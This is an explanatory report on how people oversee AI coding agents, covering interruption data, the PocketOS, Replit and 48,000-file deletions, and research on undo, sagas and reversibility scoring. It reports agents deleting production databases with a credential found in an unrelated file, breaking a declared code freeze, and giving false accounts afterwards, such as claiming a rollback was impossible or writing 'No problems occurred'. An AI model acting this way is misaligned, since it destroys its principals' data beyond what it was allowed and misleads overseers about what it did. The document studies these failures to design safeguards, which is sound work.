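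An agent that stopped as soon as its user sent a message, and then waited, would score zero because the benchmark counts only completed tasks. A test of emergency stops would instead have to record how long after the command the agent made its last change, which processes were still running, and whether the user could tell what the agent had left unfinished. It should also vary the wording of the command, including the misspellings and extra words that a frightened person would type. Yue's case suggests that such a test would reveal faults in the surrounding software as often as in the model.

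### How often people interrupt

People do interrupt agents in everyday use, at least when programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in the same month as Yue's posts, examined how people used Claude Code, along with a broader set of agent actions from customers who build on the company's models. Claude Code still required manual approval by default at the time.

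*Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which doesn't leave much time to intervene, but the very longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

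The same people who approve more freely also interrupt more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That fits the numbers, and it would be a sensible way to use limited attention. But part of the rise in interruptions may have a simpler explanation. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the only way to refuse, so interruptions could increase without anyone becoming more watchful. Anthropic also cautions that some of the growth in automatic approval may just be people adjusting the settings to a preference they already had.

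Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. According to Blockchain News's summary, such rules would add friction without making anyone safer, because experienced users develop more efficient ways of monitoring an agent. Anthropic favours better monitoring of agents after release, since tests before release cannot show how people will supervise them in practice.

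The conclusion about approving every action is probably right, but Anthropic's later experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, is more direct evidence for it than the February data. The February study counts approvals and interruptions but doesn't measure how much harm got past the people who were interrupting, so it cannot show that their way of monitoring is as safe as the one it replaced.

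Interruption rates don't show how many mistakes users miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner's agent goes wrong in 6% of turns and the beginner interrupts in five cases out of six. The interruption rate is 5%, and mistakes get through in 1% of turns. An experienced user attempts harder work, the agent goes wrong in 18% of turns, and the user catches half of the mistakes. The interruption rate is now 9%, and mistakes also get through in 9% of turns. Anthropic observed these two interruption rates, but they would fit equally well with an experienced user who catches nearly every mistake. Real interruptions are even harder to interpret, because people also stop an agent when they dislike its design or remember something they forgot to say.

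Other losses would not appear in the data. An interruption that comes after the damage counts the same as one that prevents it. People who lost work and gave up on the product never become experienced users. In the data from Anthropic's business customers, the researchers could see only single actions and could not reconstruct how they combined over time, so they would have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that led to harm. Programmers also have advantages over a mailbox owner, because they are often at the keyboard while the agent works and can use version control to recover many of the files it changes.

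The objection to requiring approval for every action also doesn't rule out requiring it for a few. A rule that required a person's consent only for permanent deletions or large payments would produce far fewer prompts, and the February figures are not evidence against it. If people are to oversee agents by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action, regulators have more reason to ask whether stepping in works. Yue was watching, noticed the problem and objected within minutes, which is about as much as anyone could expect from someone supervising an agent by phone.

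## The PocketOS and Replit deletions and what made recovery possible

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on, along with the backups. By his own account, founder Jer Crane had nine seconds to stop the agent, compared with the few minutes Yue had to stop hers. PocketOS got the data back about three days later.

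### One request to the hosting company

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, which hosts other companies' software and data. The agent PocketOS used was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage.

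To do this, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. The volume specified in the request held the production data.

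Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running such commands. A permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. To refuse it for the right reason, he would have had to recognise that string as the production database.

Crane, the agent and Railway each gave an explanation. Railway's is in Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

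| | Crane | The agent, when Crane asked it afterwards | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agent deleted the volume | It decided on its own to "fix" the credential problem | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and did not check | It took deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated |
| What the token could do | Every token could do everything, and nothing warned him | No explanation | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
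| What happened to the backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too | No explanation | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies off-site |
| Whether the data could come back | Railway had no answer after 30 hours | It called such a deletion "irreversible" | Railway recovered all of it |

The accounts agree on the main events and differ mostly about Railway's design. Crane overstates his case about tokens, since Railway did offer ones limited to a single workspace or project. But those limits don't restrict which operations a token allows. A token for managing PocketOS's live domains would presumably have needed access to the live project, so even a narrower token might have let the agent delete the volume. Crane wants tokens that permit only particular operations, and one limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion.

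The two accounts of the backups are compatible. The backups a customer sets up could have been deleted with the volume, as Railway's documentation warned, while Railway's own disaster-recovery copies survived elsewhere. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway restored.

The agent's explanation is the weakest evidence of the three, as the confession of Yue's agent was in her case. Crane confirms one part of it, that nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent also said it had broken its rules, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, a version control program, and does not mention storage volumes.

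### Forty-eight hours in the dashboard, none through the API

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website for managing an account, Railway put the volume in a queue and emailed her a link to restore it within 48 hours. If a program requested the same deletion through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it.

The protection therefore depended on the route a request took rather than on what it would destroy. People mostly used the dashboard, while scripts and agents used the API. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out requests immediately. That is reasonable for a script that someone has written and tested, but an agent generates its commands as it works.

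Railway already knew that its API offered no undo for deleted volumes. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer lost a production database through the same API request. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), wrote in *Postgress volume lost* that they were trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, and that the API documentation warned of permanent deletion. The customer does not mention an agent, so the missing undo seems to have also affected people who deleted volumes themselves.

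That employee also told the customer that the data was gone. Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, including those who never set up their own. If so, Railway might have been able to recover this database too. PocketOS got its data back after Crane's post had spread widely online, and customers can't plan around a recovery that depends on how hard the hosting company tries.

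Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. In the meantime, PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

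Railway then extended the 48-hour window to all deletions, including those made through the API, and delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested making the user type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and one with access to the mailbox might be able to approve the deletion by email. A text message to the owner's phone would be harder to get around, but it would also hold up every automated script that deletes old volumes. A grace period lets those scripts keep running because nobody has to approve each deletion.

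A grace period only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if the agent had deleted an archive that nobody opened at weekends, a 48-hour window starting on Friday afternoon would have closed on Sunday. The email with the restoration link therefore has to reach a person who will read it before the deadline.

The window also protects only against the deletion of a volume. If the agent had instead emptied the tables inside it, there would have been no deleted volume to restore, and recovery would have required an earlier version of the database. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) announces commands for restoring a database to an earlier moment, such as 30 minutes ago. The restored version goes into a separate service and leaves the current one unchanged, so a mistaken restoration does no further harm.

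Abdelwahab also claims that Railway's newer connection for AI tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because it gives agents a fixed set of operations and short-lived tokens. But the PocketOS agent did not use that connection. It found a powerful token in a file and called the API directly, and another agent could still do the same. That agent could no longer destroy a volume immediately, which is a more dependable protection than hoping it uses the intended connection.

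### Replit and the rollback that was supposed to be impossible

Nine months earlier, an agent had deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent ran destructive commands even though he had declared a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

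The freeze, like Yue's request to wait, was an instruction to the model. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin as concluding that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin said that when he tried another one two days after the deletion came to light, the agent broke it within seconds.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the software. Replit began separating development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without touching the code. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze during development should damage only test data.

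After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

The PocketOS agent also misjudged what could be undone. If its explanation is true, it first underestimated the damage by assuming that the deletion would affect only staging. Afterwards it described deleting a database volume as irreversible, but Railway then recovered the data.

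Someone who wrongly believes that an action can be undone may approve it too readily, while someone who wrongly believes it is permanent may let a grace period run out or spend days rebuilding records that one command could have restored. Neither error is surprising, because recovery depends on how long the host keeps deleted volumes, where it stores copies and whether those copies work. An agent usually cannot see any of this, but the model will still give a fluent answer if someone asks.

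The system that holds the data is a better source of information about whether a deletion can be undone. Railway could reply to each deletion request with the time the deletion becomes final and a link to undo it. An approval prompt could show the same information before the user decides. After a loss, the owner should check with the host and try to restore the data before concluding that it is gone.

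She should also be careful about letting the agent do the repairs. Abdelwahab observes that, unlike a person, who tends to stop and ask for help after a mistake, an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

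### How often people get their files back

PocketOS and SaaStr both recovered their data, but many people do not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the broadest evidence so far, from 290 public reports between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness not yet shown to have hurt anyone. The paper's figures on consequences come from the first two groups and leave out reports that lack the relevant detail.

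| What the reports describe | Share of reports where this is known |
|---|---|
| **Recovery** | |
| Easy, for example with a version-control command | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Impossible for some of the data | 17% |
| Impossible for all of the data | 23% |
| **What the agent did after the damage** | |
| Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
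| Recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| Gave a false account | 11% |
| **When the user noticed** | |
| Immediately | 83% |
| Later | 10% |
| Not at all | 8% |

Lemkin's rollback would count as an easy recovery once he tried it, while PocketOS's recovery would count as one that took substantial effort. In 40% of the reports, at least some of the data was permanently lost. The paper covers files on users' own computers, where there may be no hosting company with spare copies.

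The PocketOS agent's long confession drew a lot of attention, but agents acknowledged the harm in only about a fifth of the reports. Much more often they continued working, so an owner can't count on her agent to report a problem. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Others invented test results or recovery steps, so Lemkin's experience was not unique.

In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent also failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session, as Yue believes hers did.

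The reports suggest roughly how much a grace period like Railway's could help. Most users noticed the damage immediately, when a grace period would still let them reverse a deletion. But only 39% of the reports involved deletion. In 44% the agent had overwritten or altered files, and in 17% it had leaked secrets, and a grace period for deletions would not help with either.

People can probably repair a larger share of agents' mistakes than the 60% in these reports, because someone who restores a file in ten seconds has less reason to write about it than someone who loses a dissertation. The reports also leave out small losses that nobody noticed.

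### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The case also involved a clear instruction and a backup in the wrong place. The story is based on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more detail. The developer was working on software for analysing historical stock-option data. He asked the agent to copy the files it needed, correct the copies and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten tasks without trouble. For the eleventh, it had to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to other folders on the computer. These pointed to the developer's working files.

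When the agent cleared out the old test environment, it followed the pointers and deleted the files they pointed to. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the error to a clean-up script that the agent had written. The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were supposed to be deleted. It then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

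It is unclear whether the developer or an automated reviewer had approved the script. Either could easily have missed the problem, because clearing the test environment was part of the task and a request to do so would have looked harmless to anyone who did not know about the junctions. Giving the agent read-only access to the original folders would have been safer, because the script could not then have deleted their contents, however it reached them.

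The developer's project used Git, but Git kept the earlier versions of the files on the same computer, and the script destroyed those too. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore their contents. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review partly because users can check the edits through version control. That reasoning fails if the agent can also delete the history. PocketOS had the same weakness, since the request that deleted its volume also removed the backups that PocketOS could see in its Railway account. Reddit users recommended keeping a copy on a remote server such as GitHub. The agent's credentials should not give it access to that copy, or the same mistake could destroy it too.

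These deletions left little time for anyone to interrupt them. The script removed about 540 files a second. If the developer had been watching and had taken ten seconds to notice, understand and press stop, he would have lost roughly 4,700 working files, assuming an even pace, but saved more than 43,000, so a stop control would have been worth having. At PocketOS, a stop control would probably have been useless because the agent sent only one request, and halting the agent would not have recalled a request that Railway had already accepted.

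Even a very quick reaction may not be enough. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, retells how an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the wrong database directory by hand in 2017 and noticed the mistake a second or two later. GitLab still lost its production database. Several of its backup systems were unusable, and it recovered from a copy that someone had happened to make for the staging system six hours earlier. A person supervising an agent is usually slower than that engineer because she first has to work out what the agent is doing, but a grace period gives her two days to catch a mistake.

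### The television season that an agent probably did not delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped the entire edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* after the production company, Mastiff, gave the agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's statement that hundreds of days of work had been lost, and noted that the agent's role was disputed.

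TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's finding that no AI was involved. Unless better evidence appears, the case does not belong on a list of agent failures. The story probably spread so quickly because the PocketOS deletion had made it easy to believe. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) opens by recalling that deletion.

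Nobody could restore the edited episodes because the backup failed, and a loss caused by an agent might have become permanent in much the same way. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the raw footage had survived. The editors can therefore remake the season, but TV4 has had to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

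## Undo for AI agents and the actions it cannot reverse

PocketOS got its data back only because its hosting company could recover it. Designers can instead prepare for recovery before an agent acts, by taking snapshots, delaying when changes take effect, or pairing each step with a compensating action. These techniques suit different kinds of action, and some actions cannot be undone with any of them.

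### Snapshots, delayed commitment and sagas

A snapshot is a copy of the state saved before the agent acts. Restoring it is simple and exact, but it erases whatever anyone else has done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on small text files, with one edit standing for the agent's and a later one for a colleague's. Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. In the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

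With delayed commitment, the agent prepares its changes out of sight, and they take effect only after a check. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works in rounds of exploring, executing and validating. The software passes on only the validated results of each round and discards the rest. A mail service could similarly hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, although the delay helps only if someone looks at them in that time. Some booking services let a customer reserve first and confirm later. Such reservations usually expire after a while, according to documentation from Restate, a company that makes software for running multi-step processes. If the agent crashes before confirming, nobody has to undo anything.

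Compensation became a general method in 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed it for databases. To complete or cancel a transaction as a whole, a database usually locks the records involved until the transaction finishes. If that takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem split the long transaction into steps T1, T2, ..., Tn, each of which releases its records as soon as it is done. They called the result a saga. Each step has a compensating action, C1 for T1 and so on, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

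T1, T2, ..., Tn

or

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

If a program is booking five seats and fails after the third, it cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

Compensation cancels a saga's own change without restoring the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book, making 43. To cancel its own seat, the saga has to subtract one, leaving 42. Writing back the original 40 would also delete the other two customers' bookings, much as the snapshot erased the colleague's edit.

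Other people can see a step in a saga and act on it before the saga cancels it. For example, while a saga holds the last seat on a flight, another customer may find the flight full and book with a different airline. Cancelling the reservation frees the seat, but the first airline has still lost that customer.

Two details of the 1987 design are useful for agents. First, the system has to store the code for each compensating action safely in advance, because it may need that code after a crash. If an agent instead relies on its language model to invent a remedy after something goes wrong, there is no assurance that a remedy will be available. Second, the last step needs no compensating action, because the saga is complete once that step succeeds. A designer can therefore put an irreversible step last, so that no later failure requires undoing it, though this does not help if the whole task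 turns out to have been a mistake.

### STRATUS and its stack of undoable steps

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human involvement. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. Only the last two can make changes, and they never do so at the same time.

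STRATUS scores a fault's severity as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The repair agent records the starting state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. The changes stay unless the score has risen or the service has crashed. If either happens, the undo agent reverses the commands, latest first, using a stack where the software has saved each command and the earlier state of whatever it changed.

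In one example, the repair agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the changes and severity returns to 15. In another, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the result. A system without undo might have to stop at 22, because it could not risk making the problem worse.

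The method requires an undo for every command, so STRATUS rejects commands that have none or replaces them with reversible ones. For instance, it replaces a file deletion with a move to a backup volume.

Undo made a large difference in a test of 13 repair problems. STRATUS solved 2 when it could try only once, 3 when it could retry but had to start from wherever the last attempt had left the service, and 9 when it could undo each failed attempt first. The best competing agent solved 6. The sample is small and the model, GPT-4o, is now old, but the three versions of STRATUS differed only in whether they could retry and undo. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems on another benchmark, but that result is less convincing. In eight of those problems, it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected components, which real faults often would not do.

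STRATUS can also miss damage that its severity score doesn't measure. If a repair cleared every alert but lost a day of customer orders, the score would improve and the orders would stay lost. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

Many agents work across several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a task that edits local files, adds a database record, changes a configuration and calls a web service. Each system keeps its own version history, if it keeps one. The paper proposes giving every task an identifier and recording each tool call under it, so that software can restore a snapshot where one exists and run a compensating action elsewhere. According to the paper, nobody has yet studied coordinated rollback across such a mix of systems for a single agent. When several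 agents share data, the software must also undo one agent's changes without undoing another's. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, cites STRATUS and already recommends that agents' actions allow rollback.

### Sorting actions by how far people can undo them

A designer needs to know which actions people can reverse before deciding whether an agent may act alone. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes, and the table shows roughly how they correspond to the five.

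| Class in *Can You Undo It?* | Meaning | Suggested policy | Nearest class in *Revisable by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Compensable |
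| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Compensable or irreversible |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit approval | Irreversible |

R1 has three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the principal must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted database fails the second requirement if only the hosting company's staff can restore it. It may pass if the customer can restore it herself, which Railway now allows for 48 hours.

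The same action can belong to different classes depending on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a richer editor. A rule that treats closing a tab as harmless would be right for some users, but others would lose an hour's writing.

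Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (57%) in R4. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, the new ratings matched the old ones for only 75 of 148 tools, and most of the others moved to a higher class. Sufi helped design the scheme and still disagreed with about half of the labels in the sample, so other people will probably disagree too.

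Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of approval prompts either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any action that changes something. The policy did better on attacks. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could identify one, while the simple rule would have stopped 18. The policy stopped the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can pass private data to a site in the address it requests.

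Zhai and colleagues summarise a whole task with a reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (number of available tools)

They use "idempotent" to mean that a tool changes nothing, although in computing the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Suppose the mailbox agent can search, read, archive, move to trash, send and permanently delete. The first four count towards the ratio, so ρ is 4/6, or about 0.67. Removing permanent deletion raises ρ to 4/5, or 0.8.

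The ratio is easy to calculate before a run, but it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm each can do. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of n actions, an average of at least (1 - ρ) × n will be difficult or impossible to undo. With the original six tools, this gives about 134 such actions in a run of 401. But if the agent archives 400 messages and sends one, the true number is 1. The inference works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

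They have stronger support for their main claim, that better planning cannot get around an irreversible action once the agent has taken it. They tested agents whose user changed the request partway through, so that it conflicted with something the agent had already done. Their method finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it and continues from there. In one run, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and the agent kept eight steps and compensated for one. Across the main experiment, a language model scored this method's results at 3.07 out of 5 and the results of starting again from scratch at 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. Going back selectively wasted 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The tools were simulated, so the experiment did not test whether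 a real hotel would agree to a cancellation.

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible. Each classification is right for a different kind of message. A correction deals with most of the harm if the agent gave the wrong date for dinner, but does nothing if the agent sent someone's medical records.

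### POLAR's graded score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a number between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the field first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent calls a tool that changes something, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call, and scores each step:

- a step with an exact inverse gets a weight w, which reflects how confident the person is in the entry;
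- a step that people can reverse only under some condition gets w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise;
- a step that people can only compensate for gets w × (1 - loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee;
- a step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, gets 0.

A sequence of undo steps gets the score of its weakest step. If three steps score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.855, the sequence scores 0.855. POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. It does not test the undo steps by running them.

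Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. One small model's airline score rose from 0.351 to 0.462, but the strongest model's fell from 0.660 to 0.541. Results for the shop were mostly worse. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are hard to reverse but may be what the customer wants.

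Even the airline gains may have little to do with the scoring. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed so many of the entries that POLAR blocked almost every change. The small model improved by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 with the full system. Perhaps the model made fewer mistakes when it could do less. The tests also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether POLAR makes an agent safer.

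A score like this measures only one of the things that matter for approval. It doesn't account for the size of the loss, so an unrefundable $3 bus ticket and an unrefundable $50,000 transfer would both score 0. Kang and colleagues also implemented a version that asks the user instead of refusing, which seems a better use of the score, but they do not have reliable results for it.

### One travel booking, three kinds of action

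Suppose an agent books a trip by holding a seat, charging a card and emailing a scan of the traveller's passport to a tour operator. The POLAR scores in this table use invented weights.

| Step | How someone could undo it | *Can You Undo It?* | *Revisable by Design* | POLAR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat for 24 hours | Release it, or let it lapse | R2, at no cost | Reversible | 0.99 |
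| Charge the card for a refundable fare | Cancel and pay a 10% fee | R2 | Compensable | 0.95 × (1 - 0.10) = 0.855 |
| Email the passport scan | Ask the recipient to delete it | R4 | Compensable if it counts as any other email, irreversible in substance | 0 |

The hold just misses R1 because the airline, an outside party, has received it and may have turned another customer away. How reversible the card charge is depends on the fare. With a 30% cancellation fee, the charge's score would drop to 0.665, and POLAR would block it. With a non-refundable fare, the charge would be as irreversible as the email.

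POLAR's verdict also depends on how the agent presents the steps. If the agent proposes all three together, the weakest step scores 0, so POLAR blocks the whole booking. If the agent proposes them one at a time, POLAR allows the first two and blocks the third. The traveller then has a paid seat but no place on the tour, unless somebody sends the scan or cancels the ticket.

A better design would follow the order of a saga. The agent first holds the seat without asking, since the hold is free to cancel. It then shows the traveller one request with the price, the cancellation terms, the tour operator's address and the document it intends to send. If she approves, it charges the card and sends the passport scan last, so that a failed payment doesn't expose the document. An agent that sent the scan first might find the seat taken and would have disclosed the document for nothing.

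### What undo cannot reach

Disclosure is the clearest limit on undo. If the scan went to the wrong address, a backup doesn't help, because the traveller never lost the document. She can ask the recipient to delete the scan, but she can't check for copies. Replacing the passport makes the old number less useful to a thief, but it doesn't make her date of birth secret again.

Similarly, an agent cannot undo a message once someone has read it, even if it contains no secrets. Some mail systems let a sender recall a message, which may remove it from the inbox, but the reader still knows what it said. If the agent wrongly told a job applicant that the post had gone to someone else, a correction an hour later would put the facts right, but it would not undo the applicant's decision to accept another offer in the meantime.

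That decision is an example of reliance. Other people make plans based on what an agent does, and undoing the action may leave them worse off. Suppose the agent emails an itinerary to a colleague, who books a non-refundable hotel for the same dates. The agent can then cancel the flight and report that it has undone everything, but the colleague still has to pay for the hotel. Waghmare and Sufi found a small version of this in a database. Someone else had added a row to an agent's table, and deleting the table returned the database exactly to its earlier state but destroyed that person's row.

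Restoring a setting may also fail to reverse its physical effects. If an agent switches off a greenhouse's heating on a freezing night, someone can switch it back on in the morning, but the seedlings will be dead. The software would still record a complete recovery because the setting has been restored.

Undo also works only if someone notices the mistake in time. A mailbox owner may learn that the agent deleted her receipts in January only when her accountant asks for them in March, and by then the trash folder is already empty. The problem is harder to see with agents that remember things between sessions. If an agent wrongly notes that its user always accepts the cheapest fare, it may act on the note for months, and correcting the note does not cancel the bookings already made.

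Researchers have paid little attention to reversing changes to the information AI agents keep between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to such agents and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability, and describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count. The survey covers research rather than products, so it cannot show how many agents on sale have an undo command.

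### Choosing how to recover

When undo is impossible or incomplete, somebody has to decide what a good recovery would be. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a malicious software update. The agent could cut the computer off from the network, run a virus scan, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. The first option is the quickest and the last is the most thorough.

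Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans for invented incidents. People tended to prefer fast plans that dealt narrowly with the problem over more thorough ones that might prevent it from happening again. This preference may not be a good guide, because the raters were judging written descriptions and would not have to live with an infection that a quick fix had missed.

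The raters also often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery involves trade-offs with no single right answer. The disagreement is also a reason for the agent to offer its principal a choice of plans when there is time.

They then trained a model on these judgements to pick the best of several plans an agent had written, and tested it on 50 computer tasks that began after some harm had occurred. In comparisons judged by people, its recoveries scored 45 Elo points higher than those of an agent that used a written list of criteria, and 120 points higher than those of the unaided agent. On the usual scale of Elo, the rating system used in chess, these gaps correspond to winning about 56% and 67% of comparisons. The method assumes that something else has already detected the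 harm, which is often the difficult part.

### Is a prompt worth showing if people can undo the action?

Approval and undo both take resources, and each makes the other less valuable. In a hypothetical example, an agent's action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, so the expected loss is $50 per action. If people can recover 90% of the loss afterwards, the expected loss falls to $5, which is the most that approval could then save.

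If a permission prompt is added, an approver who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the rate among Anthropic's testers, saves 13.6% of $5, or $0.68. One who catches 80% saves $4. If reading the prompt takes 36 seconds and the approver's time costs $50 an hour, each prompt costs $0.50. It is then barely worth showing to the first approver but well worth showing to the second.

| Share of the loss that people can recover | Expected loss without a prompt | Saved by an approver who catches 13.6% | Saved by an approver who catches 80% |
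|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $6.80 | $40.00 |
| 90% | $5.00 | $0.68 | $4.00 |
| 99% | $0.50 | $0.07 | $0.40 |

When none of the loss can be recovered, even the inattentive approver saves more than 13 times the value of her attention. Prompting her stops being worthwhile once people can recover about 93% of the loss. For the attentive approver, the threshold is just under 99%.

In this example, undo alone saves $45 per action, compared with $40 for an attentive approver alone. A company that can afford only one of them should build undo, as long as it costs no more than $5 per action above the cost of the approval prompt. The calculation slightly overstates the prompt's benefit, because it leaves out the harmless actions that the approver refuses by mistake and the attention that each request takes away from the next.

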